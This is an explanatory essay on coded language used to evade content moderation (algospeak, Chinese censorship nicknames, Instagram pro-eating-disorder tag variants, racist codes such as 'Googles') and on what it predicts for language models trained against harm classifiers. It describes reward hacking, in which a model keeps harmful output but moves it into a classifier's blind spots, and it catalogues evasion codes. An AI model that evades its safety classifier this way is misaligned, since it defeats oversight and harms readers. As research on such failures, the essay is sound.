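# What coded language under content moderation shows about training language models against classifiers

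## What is being compared, and what exactly is the prediction?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules. Large platforms do much of this by machine, and people who expect a machine to remove their words often choose other words. On TikTok, "seggs" stands for sex and "unalive" for killing or suicide. Coded language here means wording chosen so that its intended readers understand a meaning that a filter or an outsider is likely to miss. Algospeak is coded language aimed at automatic moderation on social media. Its users choose their wording by guessing how that moderation works, because platforms disclose little about what their systems look for.

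Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use similar software in training. A program that scores posts for hate speech can also score a chatbot's answers, and a developer can then train the chatbot to earn better scores. The history of moderation may help predict how this training changes the chatbot's answers. If people under a filter mostly gave up the harmful content, that is some reason to expect the same of a model trained against a classifier. If they mostly kept the content and changed its form, the model might produce fewer flagged answers without a corresponding drop in harm.

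### From a post to a deletion

The simplest filter checks each comment for exact matches with a list of banned words. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach describe two weaknesses of such lists. Users work out which words are banned and change the spelling, and the lists also block innocent words that contain a banned string, such as "association". Pattern-matching rules can allow "association", but they cannot determine whether a word is acceptable in a particular sentence.

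Most large platforms therefore also use classifiers. A classifier is a program that scores how well a text fits a category, such as hate speech. Its developers collect many texts, have people label each one, and fit a statistical model to the labels. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores short texts for "toxicity", roughly the likelihood that a comment is rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. According to Gorwa and colleagues, its first version learned from comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteer editors argue about articles. A classifier trained on those comments has little evidence for scoring wording that the editors never used.

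A classifier's score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes the consequences Facebook used in the summer of 2022. A classifier for violence and incitement gave each comment a score between 0 and 1. Above a first threshold, Facebook hid the comment from everyone except viewers who had chosen to see all comments. Above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author, who also could not post for a day if they had a recent violation. User reports could still lead to the removal of a comment with a low score, and other systems could exempt one with a high score.

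Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same separation. One model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and another system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. A company can therefore change what it removes without changing the classifier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a higher threshold for removal in January 2025, when he said that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

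### Recall and false positives

Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Harmful, in coded language | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. False positives are harmless texts that it flags, here 200. They make up only 2% of the harmless texts but 71% of everything flagged, because harmless texts are so much more common. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but also lower recall. Meta illustrates the difficulty with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline is still false, but a version with two small word changes is true, so the software has to ignore the first change but not the second.

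The 80% figure is an average, since the classifier in the example catches 95% of the plainly worded harm and 20% of the coded harm. Coded language is a blind spot here, meaning a kind of harmful text that the classifier usually fails to flag. Recall therefore depends on what people write as well as on the classifier. If the people who wrote the 80 plain texts all switched to code, the number of harmful texts flagged would drop from 80 to about 20, even though the classifier and the amount of harm stayed the same. Nobody could detect this drop in recall from the flags alone, because computing recall requires finding the harmful texts that the classifier missed, usually by having people read a sample of all the texts.

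Blind spots also change as classifiers improve. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its newer systems can follow fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. In early tests, they caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This comparison does not give the systems' recall on coded wording, because it leaves out whatever both the reviewers and the software missed.

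### Who writes in code

Some coded language serves clearly harmful purposes. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities promoting eating disorders, whose members write "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", their word for images meant to inspire thinness. They also post pictures of deer and fawns to romanticise frailty. In some videos, the word "accountability" appears with these pictures, and members recognise it as a cue to post their heights and weights in the comments. Meta also mentions coded language used in drug sales.

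Other people use the same devices to protect themselves. Sex educators write "seggs" because they expect a platform to take down a video about contraception. People who support others through self-harm disguise the word for it. Chinese users discussing Xi Jinping under political censorship have written "narrow-necked bottle", which in Mandarin differs from his name only in tone. People disguise words partly because of false positives, which can be serious. Gorwa and colleagues note that YouTube's counter-terrorism systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war.

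A filter receives the same characters whether "seggs" appears in the caption of a health lesson or in an illegal advertisement, so a platform that bans the word blocks both. This complicates the use of the human record as evidence. When a sex educator rewords a caption and avoids a mistaken deletion, it shows that people can find wording that a filter misses. Because the caption was harmless, it doesn't show whether harmful content survives moderation, which is what matters for the comparison with trained models.

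### How a classifier enters the training of a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the texts it might write in reply to a prompt. In training, researchers call this distribution the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by repeating three steps. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A scorer that is a learned model is called a reward model. A harm classifier can serve as one if the developer reverses its scale, so that a low harm score gives a high reward.

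*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number determined whether the update made that answer more or less likely, and how strongly. So if four answers received harm scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the update would make the first two less likely and the last two more likely. Even if the answer scored 0.1 were harmful in a way that the classifier could not detect, the update would still make it more likely, without the model needing any intention to evade the classifier.

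Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. In its simplest form, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the price of moving away. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions agree. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the usual reasons for the penalty: it stabilises training, preserves fluency and limits reward hacking, meaning high reward earned in ways the developer did not intend. The same paper points out a side effect. If the starting model gives bad outputs some probability, the policy that is optimal under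 the penalty still gives them some.

The penalty can be quite loose in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed as training went on. As a second precaution, DeepSeek used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

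All of this involves a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what one cares about. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the word to human preference data, which developers collect because nobody can write down precisely what a good answer is. A classifier's safety score is likewise a proxy for the absence of harm.

Where the developer puts the classifier also matters. Many companies run one on a deployed chatbot's answers and replace the flagged ones with a refusal, which blocks particular texts without changing the model. A classifier used as a reward in training changes what the model tends to write, so this is the use that resembles people adapting to a filter.

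### The prediction

The name evasive drift will stand for the outcome that the comparison with human users suggests. It consists of three claims about a model trained against a classifier:

1. The number of outputs that the classifier flags falls.
2. The amount of harm in the outputs does not fall in proportion.
3. The harm that remains has moved into the classifier's blind spots.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The developer already has the counts of flagged outputs. Measuring harm requires a judge that is independent of the classifier. Showing that harmful outputs have shifted into the classifier's blind spots requires sorting the remaining ones by kind and comparing the proportions with those before training.

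We can reuse the earlier table as a record of 10,000 answers from a model before training, and compare it with three hypothetical outcomes of training. In each outcome, the classifier still catches 95% of plain harm and 20% of coded harm.

| | Flagged answers | Harmful answers | Harmful answers in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 280 | 100 | 20 |
| Harm removed | 28 | 10 | 2 |
| Evasive drift | 28 | 40 | 40 |
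| Only false positives removed | 80 | 100 | 20 |

In the row "harm removed", flags and harm both fall by 90% and coded language keeps its one-fifth share of the harm, so the claim about flags is true and the other two are false. Under evasive drift, the developer sees the same 28 flags, but four times as many harmful answers remain, all of them in code. In the bottom row, flags fall by 71% while harm stays the same, without shifting into code. The model has only stopped writing the harmless answers that the classifier used to flag by mistake, perhaps by avoiding sexual health altogether.

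Published results can be hard to place in such a table. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with a moderation classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers trained a small language model with a reward of 1 whenever the classifier rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. To check that the model had not just learned to satisfy this classifier, they measured safety with two other models. In the mode without visible reasoning, one of these, a classifier called WildGuard, rated 64.7% of answers safe before training and 100% after. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of these refusals were appropriate, since the test prompts were mostly harmful, but the model also became much less useful as an assistant. The result is closest to the row "harm removed".

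The developers then tried a mixed reward that favoured helpfulness and penalised both unsafe answers and refusals. Refusals dropped to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 35.3% of answers unsafe before training and 1.9% after it, a nineteenfold reduction. The other judge, a much larger general-purpose language model, rated 52.5% unsafe before and 13.5% after, only a fourfold reduction. A gap like this would appear if harm survived in forms that classifiers tend to miss, but also if the larger model were simply stricter and counted some harmless answers as unsafe. Someone would have to read the disputed answers to find out which explanation is right. Harm fell a good deal by both measures, which counts against any version of the prediction in which training only changes the wording.

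The general idea is older than language models. It draws on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and on the contest between spammers and mail filters. A recent version appears in *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025), which argues that training a model to avoid a filter often pushes its answers towards the filter's threshold, where small errors in the score produce both more missed harm and more false positives. The paper's main experiment compares untrained models with models rewarded for staying away from the threshold, so it tests the proposed remedy more directly than it tests this diagnosis. Evasive drift is broader than drift towards the threshold, because a harmful answer in a blind spot need not score near the threshold. It may score 0.02, as low as a harmless answer.

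The prediction also requires answers that a classifier passes and that a reader can still understand and use. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested coded versions of COVID-19 misinformation at five strengths, with seven language models standing in for human readers and moderators. Heavier coding lowered both detection and understanding.

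## How can a text stay readable to people and be missed by a filter?

A writer who uses heavier coding loses readers, because they have to work out each code. Someone who sees "seggs" for the first time can say it aloud and hear "sex". Saying "accountant" aloud doesn't reveal that some TikTok users write it for "sex worker", so the reader must already know the usage or guess it from the rest of the post.

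A filter can miss "seggs" and "accountant" for different reasons. "Seggs" may be missing from its word list or training texts. "Accountant" appears in plenty of training texts, but nearly all of them are harmless, so the classifier has learned to treat the word as harmless. If a platform blocked "accountant," it would mostly remove harmless posts.

### How readers recover the meaning

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classify coded expressions by how a reader recovers the meaning, rather than by topic or the writer's purpose. They started from six earlier taxonomies and linguistic theory, then revised the categories against real posts until a fresh sample of 300 required no new top-level class. The final taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. The paper lists the classes without grouping them, but they fall roughly into groups according to what a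 reader has to use to work out the meaning.

| What the reader uses | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look or sound of the word | Orthographic transformation | "w33d" for weed |
| | Phonetic substitution | "not see" for Nazi |
| | Morpho-lexical encoding (new words from old parts) | "covidiot" |
| | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | an emoji that depicts the thing meant |
| A learned convention or rule | Formal compression | "DV" for domestic violence |
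| | Formal encoding systems | "1312" for ACAB, an anti-police slogan, by position in the alphabet |
| | Conventional sign reassignment | "accountant" for sex worker |
| | Referential alias encoding | "The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson |
| | Cross-linguistic transformation | "muerte" for death |
| Inference from context | Semantic circumlocution | "that kind of content" for pornography |
| | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | "snow" for cocaine |

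These groups overlap. A reader could work out "snow" from the colour of the drug, but most people who understand it have probably just learned it. Some codes also combine several mechanisms, including 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions in the paper's data. To read "161" as a reference to anti-fascism, a reader has to turn the digits into the letters AFA and then know that these stand for "Anti-Fascist Action".

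Those expressions came from 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts that two annotators labelled by hand. The most common class, phonetic substitution, appeared in 331 posts. Almost 45% of the posts contained coded language, but this is a poor estimate of how common it is online, because the researchers found some of the posts by searching for likely code words. Coded language can be very rare in a sample chosen without such a search. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found it in 19.

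The title of that paper is an example. In Mandarin, "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*. Spoken quickly, it sounds like *bao chi*, which could be written with characters that mean "newspaper" and "eat". A customer who wants to warn other Chinese speakers without offending the owner can write "newspaper eat" in English. Machine translation doesn't help the owner much, because the phrase is already in English and makes no sense. Wan and colleagues count such a phrase as coded because the writer disguised the meaning on purpose. Dialect and jargon can be just as hard for an outsider to follow, but people who write in them are using their community's ordinary words. The annotators sometimes struggled to tell coded language from dialect and jargon, and one suspected code turned out to be a Beijing dialect word.

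Meaning that readers infer from context is even harder for a filter to detect, because the wording doesn't have to change. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives the example of "let him cook", which young gamers say both to encourage a skilled player and to mock someone who is about to lose. A program that scores the phrase alone cannot distinguish the two uses.

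### The price of a disguise

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's model of conversation to describe the writer's problem. Clark treats language as a joint action, in which speakers and the people they address work together to get a meaning across. They rely on common ground, the shared knowledge that lets one of them recover what the other only hints at. A bystander may hear every word and still miss the point. In algospeak the bystander is a moderation system, and the writer tries to be understood by the human audience but not by the system. Clark also holds that people try to keep their joint effort low, so a writer who codes a message too heavily asks for more work than many readers will do.

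The paper expresses the loss of readers as a logistic curve, which starts high, drops fastest in the middle and flattens near zero:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here U is the share of readers who understand a message, and d is the amount of coding, which in the experiment was the number of altered words. The midpoint β is the amount of coding at which half of the readers understand the message, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. With β = 3 and α = 2, about 98% of readers would understand a message with one altered word, 50% with three, and 2% with five. More common ground raises β, so the same readers can understand more heavily coded messages.

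Detection follows a similar curve, D(d), with its own midpoint. A writer who wants to reach many people and avoid the filter should choose the d that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)). The maximum depends heavily on which curve falls first. Suppose both curves have a steepness of 2, the detector's midpoint is two altered words and the readers' midpoint is four. The best choice is then three altered words, which 88% of readers understand and the detector flags 12% of the time, for a product of about 78%. If we swap the midpoints, so that readers stop understanding before the detector stops flagging, three altered words is still the best choice, but the product is only 1.4%.

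To find out which case is more realistic, the researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. They required that the language model GPT-4o recognise each statement as misinformation, and had it choose the six words that mattered most to its judgement. A researcher then altered one to five words per statement, using seven strategies: respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another word, abbreviating, substituting emoji, paraphrasing, using a code word, and writing a word as it sounds. This produced 700 items, one for each combination of statement, number of altered words and strategy.

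Seven language models were tested on these items in two ways. The detection test was to judge whether a statement contained misinformation. The understanding test was to reconstruct the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The trade-off was sharpest for code words. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the fitted curve for detection shows that it took about 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past the detector. The curve for understanding reached its midpoint at 0.85, so a single code word was enough to push meaning recovery below half, and the model reconstructed only about 40% of such words. An appendix gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for detection, which would widen the gap. All seven models lost the meaning of code words before they lost the ability to flag the statement.

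Respelling words as non-words had nearly the opposite effect. With five such words in each statement, GPT-4o-mini could still reconstruct most of them, but it also flagged over 80% of the statements. Swapping "3" for "e" is so familiar that it hides very little from a language model.

When the researchers respelled words as other existing words, GPT-4o-mini's understanding lasted slightly longer than its detection. Detection reached its midpoint at 4.2 alterations and understanding at 4.6. The gap is narrow, and the curve for understanding fitted the data only moderately well, so this is weak evidence that a disguised text can evade a detector while most readers still understand it. Some models also flagged statements full of emoji even though they could not decode them, which suggests that strange wording can itself lead a model to flag a text.

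The experiment's main weakness is that no people took part, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Models may be better than people at undoing odd spellings because they have seen so many of them, but the test required nearly the exact original word, whereas a person scrolling through a feed only needs the gist. The code words were also new to the models, so the experiment measured what happens when writer and reader have agreed on nothing in advance. Twenty English sentences on one topic are a small basis for general claims. I trust the contrast between code words and respellings, which is large and has an obvious explanation, much more than the midpoints.

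### What the reader has to know already

Readers get almost no information from an arbitrary code they haven't learned. A writer who uses "accountant" to mean "sex worker" must expect the audience to know the convention already. Respelled words require much less learning, since anyone who knows the original word already has most of what they need to recognize the new spelling.

BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes how the comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of Pearlman's videos about him in a single day. Epstein owned a notorious private island, so the name makes sense to anyone who has followed the story, but Pearlman said that a large part of the audience would not know whom he meant.

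People who use the same platform can also lack common ground. Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions used by children and young teenagers and asked 24 people aged 11 to 14 to explain them in their own words. They compared this group's understanding with that of 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models, including GPT-4. They report significant gaps in the models' understanding and describe a growing distance between young users and the adults who are supposed to protect them. Most of the expressions are ordinary slang that nobody invented to escape a filter, but a bully can still exploit their obscurity, which comes from age and habit.

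Once a group has learned a coded word, its members can also use it to convey something about themselves. According to an interview published by the University of Illinois, a video by a lesbian couple turned "le dollar bean", a way of reading "le$bean" aloud, into a popular self-description among lesbian TikTok users. Some altered spellings of "Israel" signal that the writer opposes the war in Gaza. Such meanings give people a reason to keep using a coded word even if no filter checks for the original.

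As more people learn a code, it reaches more readers, but moderators and software developers can learn it too. "Unalive" has spread far beyond TikTok and now hides very little. Information about the general mechanisms behind codes can also help a filter detect codes that are new to it. In tests by Firoozfar and colleagues, the language model GPT-5.4 found more of the coded posts when its instructions described the 11 classes.

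A small group with a stable membership can evade a filter more easily, because it can teach newcomers a private vocabulary and doesn't need strangers to understand it. Anyone who wants to persuade the general public of a false claim about vaccines must stay close to wording that strangers can read. The comparison with a trained model therefore depends partly on who has to understand the model's answer.

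### Writing for an imagined filter

People on social media rarely know what a filter detects. In interviews in the summer of 2022, nineteen TikTok creators explained how they guessed. Some had posted videos to see which ones disappeared, and others had read the platform's rules or copied other creators. Most concluded that TikTok checks on-screen text, captions and hashtags, so they often disguised a word in writing but said it plainly. Others believed that TikTok also checks speech, and one sex educator whispered certain words.

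A few creators added the words "fake body" to harmless videos in which people wore little clothing, hoping the software would read the label and not mistake the videos for nudity. This code was meant for the filter rather than for human viewers. The creators generally thought that algospeak worked, but they judged this mostly by which videos disappeared and which stayed up. They had also been chosen for the interviews because they used algospeak, so people who had tried it and given up would be missing.

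The platforms say much of this effort is unnecessary. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all told BBC News that they have no lists of forbidden words. But users have reason to suspect hidden rules about particular words, because platforms have restricted other kinds of content. In 2019, leaked documents showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who looked poor or "ugly", and Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025.

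A code can spread even without a filter to evade. In August 2025, during protests in the United States against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they believed platforms were hiding news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence of this. According to Aleksic, viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and engaged more with the "festival" videos, so these did better than plain videos about the protests. People took this success as proof that the censorship was real.

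The largest body of evidence on such beliefs comes from China. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) examined 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and probably made their videos with Douyin's rules in mind. The creators narrate the videos and print the narration as captions. Alterations are easy to spot because the creators disguise words only in the captions. Zhao counted only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, so the results are a lower bound.

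About 80% of the channels altered words at least some of the time, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Words about killing were the most likely to be altered, yet even they appeared unaltered more than 94% of the time. If a filter did penalize these words, most of the videos risked the penalty anyway.

Zhao also restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check their texts for sensitive language. The creators had altered 171 words in this sample, but the tools together flagged only 61 of them, or 36%. The tools also raised thousands of warnings about words that the creators had left alone. This shows that people who study the same filter for a living can have quite different ideas of it, though it doesn't show what Douyin removes, since the makers of the tools are guessing too. A vice-president of Douyin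 has dismissed many of the supposed sensitive words as rumours and said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce.

Creators disguised words more often where a public rule forbade them. Chinese advertising law bans claims such as "the best" or "the first". Creators disguised 3.0% of such words in videos that contained a paid advertisement, compared with 2.2% in videos that the same channels posted on the same day without one. For words about the police, the rate was lower in the videos with advertisements (1.3%, compared with 3.3%). Only 498 videos contained advertisements, so these differences are suggestive at best. Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape their coding more than the moderation itself does. The data fit that conclusion, but Zhao could not observe the platforms' filters and so could not check whether those beliefs were accurate.

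A coded post is direct evidence only that its writer expected the filter to catch the plain version and miss the code. The plain version might have passed, and the filter might have recognised the code but let the post through because it was harmless. Counting codes also misses people who decided to say nothing. Zhao found hardly any disguised references to Xi Jinping or LGBTQ topics, and suspects that creators avoided these subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe.

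## What happened to people's vocabulary after words were banned?

Instagram's ban on eating-disorder tags is the best-documented case, because its date is known and researchers collected posts from before and after it. A tag, or hashtag, is a word marked with "#" that links posts by people who may not follow one another. According to *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018), journalists in early 2012 criticised Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest for hosting communities that promote eating disorders. By May, Instagram had blocked searches for some of these communities' tags and put warnings in front of others. Users could still write "thinspiration" or "thighgap" under a photo, but nobody could find the photo by searching for the word.

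### Seventeen tags and their variants

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from these communities, dated 2011 to 2014. They searched for tags resembling 17 that Instagram had restricted and found 672 variants, or about 40 for each original. "Thighgap" alone had 107, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, Georgia Tech's announcement of the study.

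The announcement describes the new tags as almost identical to the old ones. This makes sense for a ban on searching, because someone who wants strangers to find a post needs a tag those strangers will think of or come across. When people typed a blocked tag, Instagram's search box helped by suggesting similar tags that were still open.

Over time the variants moved further from the originals. Chancellor and colleagues measured this by edit distance, the number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one word into another. "Thynspiration" is one letter away from "thinspiration", and "thygap" is three away from "thighgap". In straight-line fits, the date accounted for only a fifth to a third of the variation in distance (R² of 0.20 to 0.34).

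The rise may have occurred because Instagram blocked the nearest spellings and users moved on to more distant ones. But the distance would also grow if users coined spellings for fun after others had taken the simplest. To separate these explanations, we would need to know when Instagram blocked each variant. Gerrard notes that the platforms published no full list of blocked terms and that the terms changed from day to day. For the same reason, we don't know how long a typical variant stayed searchable.

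The headline of Georgia Tech's announcement also says that banning words "makes it worse". This claim is based on the finding that posts with variant tags received 30% more likes and 15% more comments than posts with the original tags. However, use of the banned tags fell by 52% on average, and the variants drew on average 68% fewer users than the originals. If an original tag had 100 users who each posted once and received 10 likes, and its variants had 32 users who each posted once and received 13 likes, the variants would collect 416 likes in total, compared with 1,000 for the original. A few tags grew several-fold, but Instagram was also growing fast in those years.

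The people who learned the new spellings were probably not typical of those who had used the old ones. Casual users may have given up when a search returned nothing, while the most committed kept looking. This would explain the extra likes and comments even if no one had become more enthusiastic. It could also explain why the variants appeared more often with talk of self-harm, isolation and suicide. The ban may still have made some people worse, for example by leaving them in a smaller and more extreme group. Testing this would require comparing the same people before and after the ban.

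### Posts without tags

Some of the users who disappeared from the tags may have kept posting without them. To look for such posts, Gerrard opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and avoided tag searches. On Instagram, Gerrard searched account names and profile descriptions for words such as "proana" (in favour of anorexia) and "thinspo", which the platform did not block there, and found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics such as "bulimia" and selected 50 blogs from those the platform then recommended. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts in the combined sample, or 30%, had any hashtag.

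Members also recognised one another by other signs. Many listed their starting, current and goal weights in their profiles. Some posted bleached-out or black-and-white photographs in a style the community knew, or ran games in which each like committed them to another hour without food. Others described themselves as "not-pro-anything", which Gerrard interprets as an attempt to reassure moderators. A moderator with a few seconds to judge a post could easily miss such signs, because some of them also appear elsewhere. Fitness accounts, for example, list goal weights too.

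These figures describe one period several years after the ban. Gerrard had no sample from before the ban, so the 30% does not show that users had dropped their tags. Most may never have used any. Gerrard found many of the Instagram accounts because their owners still used the plain words in their names or profiles, which Instagram did not check.

They may also have had little use for tags by then. After Gerrard browsed a few relevant boards on Pinterest, the company began sending almost daily emails recommending similar images. Newcomers may need a search term to find such content, but members who already follow the right accounts don't. Gerrard suggests that the bans seemed designed to protect newcomers and did little about people already in the network.

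### Nicknames on Chinese microblogs

Chen, Zhang and Wilson, in *Tweeting Under Pressure*, followed 280,250 users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, for 44 days in the spring of 2013. Their program saved posts and later checked which ones had disappeared, using Weibo's error messages to distinguish censored posts from those that users had deleted themselves. The researchers identified 37 news topics and had two native speakers look for substitutes for names and other words among the 100 words most closely associated with each topic. After excluding any substitute that had appeared more than 100 times before the topic began, they found new substitutes in 11 of the 37 topics.

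The most heavily censored topic concerned a county official whose expensive wristwatch drew ridicule after an earthquake. Weibo removed 82% of the saved posts about it, and users gave the official nicknames such as "Brother No-Watch". Weibo removed 36% of the saved posts about the next topic, a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping. Many people wrote "Beijing taxi driver" in place of the driver's name. At first the name and the phrase were equally common. About ten hours after Weibo began to delete posts containing the name, use of the phrase rose sharply and use of the name declined.

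Only about 9% of the users in these topics wrote both an original word and a substitute. The rest kept using whichever they had used first. The vocabulary shifted because people who joined the conversation later mostly chose the substitute.

Both heavily censored topics fit the idea that deletion drives people to new words, but the others give it less support. Weibo removed 20% of the posts about bird flu, and nobody seems to have invented a substitute. On the first day of discussion about a woman's death at a shopping centre, Weibo deleted posts, but people started using substitutes on the following days, after the deletions had stopped. Users also filled one uncensored topic with a new nickname that was simply a joke. Many people would have called the man "Beijing taxi driver" even without censorship.

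Chen and colleagues found that substitutes were more common in comments than in posts, even though Weibo, as far as they could tell, removed comments only when it deleted the post they were under. Either commenters expected a filter that did not exist, or they had other reasons to use the nicknames. The comparison may also exaggerate the share of substitutes, because the researchers downloaded each day's comments overnight and missed those under posts that Weibo had already deleted. Those posts may have contained the plain names more often.

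In *Be Appropriate and Funny*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) sorted 548 coded names from Chinese social media by apparent purpose. They classed only 6.6% as made to avoid censorship. Another 26% were for humour or vividness, 16% expressed strong feeling or sarcasm, 25% had mixed purposes, and the rest had other origins. Even if every mixed case was partly an attempt to avoid censorship, that motive would have played a part in less than a third of the names. These percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the purposes instead of asking the people who invented the names.

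Readers need some background knowledge to understand many of the names. "Instant Noodles" meant Zhou Yongkang, a senior politician, because his name shares a character with the noodle brand Master Kang. "Tomato" meant Chongqing because the Chinese word for it sounds like "western red city", and Chongqing was the centre of a revival of Communist songs and slogans. When nine native speakers who used Chinese social media tried to identify the people behind 187 such names, they scored 76%, with half credit for an unsure answer. They tended to fail on new nicknames and on people they had not followed in the news.

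It is harder to say how long these names lasted. The topics that Chen and colleagues studied ran for 2 to 14 days, so a nickname could disappear because people had lost interest in the story. Over longer periods, censors do catch up. *How May 35th Freedoms Have Blossomed With China's Martian Language* (Moody, 2017) describes how they eventually work out terms in "Martian", a playful script that disguises Chinese characters, and add them to blacklists. A post that one service blocks may still appear on another, so a term may not disappear everywhere at once.

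Censors can also block too much as they pursue new words. *Creative Language Encoding under Censorship* (Ji and Knight, 2018) gives an example from July 2012, when a rainstorm killed 77 people in Beijing and the government's slow response angered many. Censors added general words such as "accident" to the blacklists, which removed posts about accidents of every kind.

### Company names and misspelled vaccines

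In September 2016, some racist users on Twitter began to write "Googles" for Black people and "Skypes" for Jews. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) traces the code to a movement called Operation Google, whose participants wanted to avoid suspension by Twitter and detection by programs such as Google's Conversation AI, the project that produced the Perspective classifier. They were responding to rules against abuse and to a new detector, not to a ban on particular words. Like "accountant", the code words were too common in harmless posts for a ban to be practical.

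The researchers searched for six code words that were already public and collected about 250,000 different English tweets from roughly the first month. Use of the words rose sharply in the first week of October and peaked around the 4th, less than two weeks after the first reported sighting. The researchers did not follow the code for long enough to say when it faded. When they later checked the accounts that had used it most, they found no new code words, and they suspected that new ones catch on slowly.

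The code replaced the names of the groups but changed little else. Hateful tweets kept the same violent verbs, far-right hashtags and antisemitic symbols, which a simple classifier could use to separate them from innocent tweets. Trained on 1,999 labelled tweets, the classifier caught 83% of the hateful ones but also flagged 25% of the innocent ones. Everyone in this sample had used one of the six words, so we can't tell from this result how well the classifier would find a code that nobody had reported.

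Opponents of vaccination faced a broader restriction during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Facebook removed or labelled false claims about the disease and Instagram attached a link to official information to many posts about it. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021) reports that users wrote "vachscene" for "vaccine", called vaccinated people "swimmers" and gave anti-vaccination groups names such as "Dance Party". In *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022) found such respellings in the posts and temporary "stories" of a sample of Instagram users who opposed vaccines.

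Neither source measures how long the codes lasted, but Steinberg describes one small experiment. On 19 October 2021, an Instagram user misspelled "vaccines" as "vachscenes" and asked in the caption whether the information link would still appear. The link had not appeared eight days later. But when Steinberg mentioned another code, "c0vid" spelled with a zero, to Twitter while reporting the article, the company replied that it was working to add the spelling to its detection systems.

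Rachel Moran, who also led the Instagram study, told Steinberg that false claims written in obscure code probably reach fewer readers, but that people who understand the code may trust the message more because it comes from someone in their own group. Coded language could therefore convince fewer new people while making existing believers harder to dissuade. Moran was judging from experience and gave no figures.

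### From code to ordinary word

People replaced uncomfortable words long before social media. The psychologist Steven Pinker called one version of this the euphemism treadmill. Speakers adopt a polite word for something unpleasant, the word gradually takes on the same associations, and speakers look for another. Psychologists in the early twentieth century used "moron" as a clinical term. After it became an insult, "mentally retarded" was the neutral term until it became offensive too, and "intellectually disabled" has largely replaced it.

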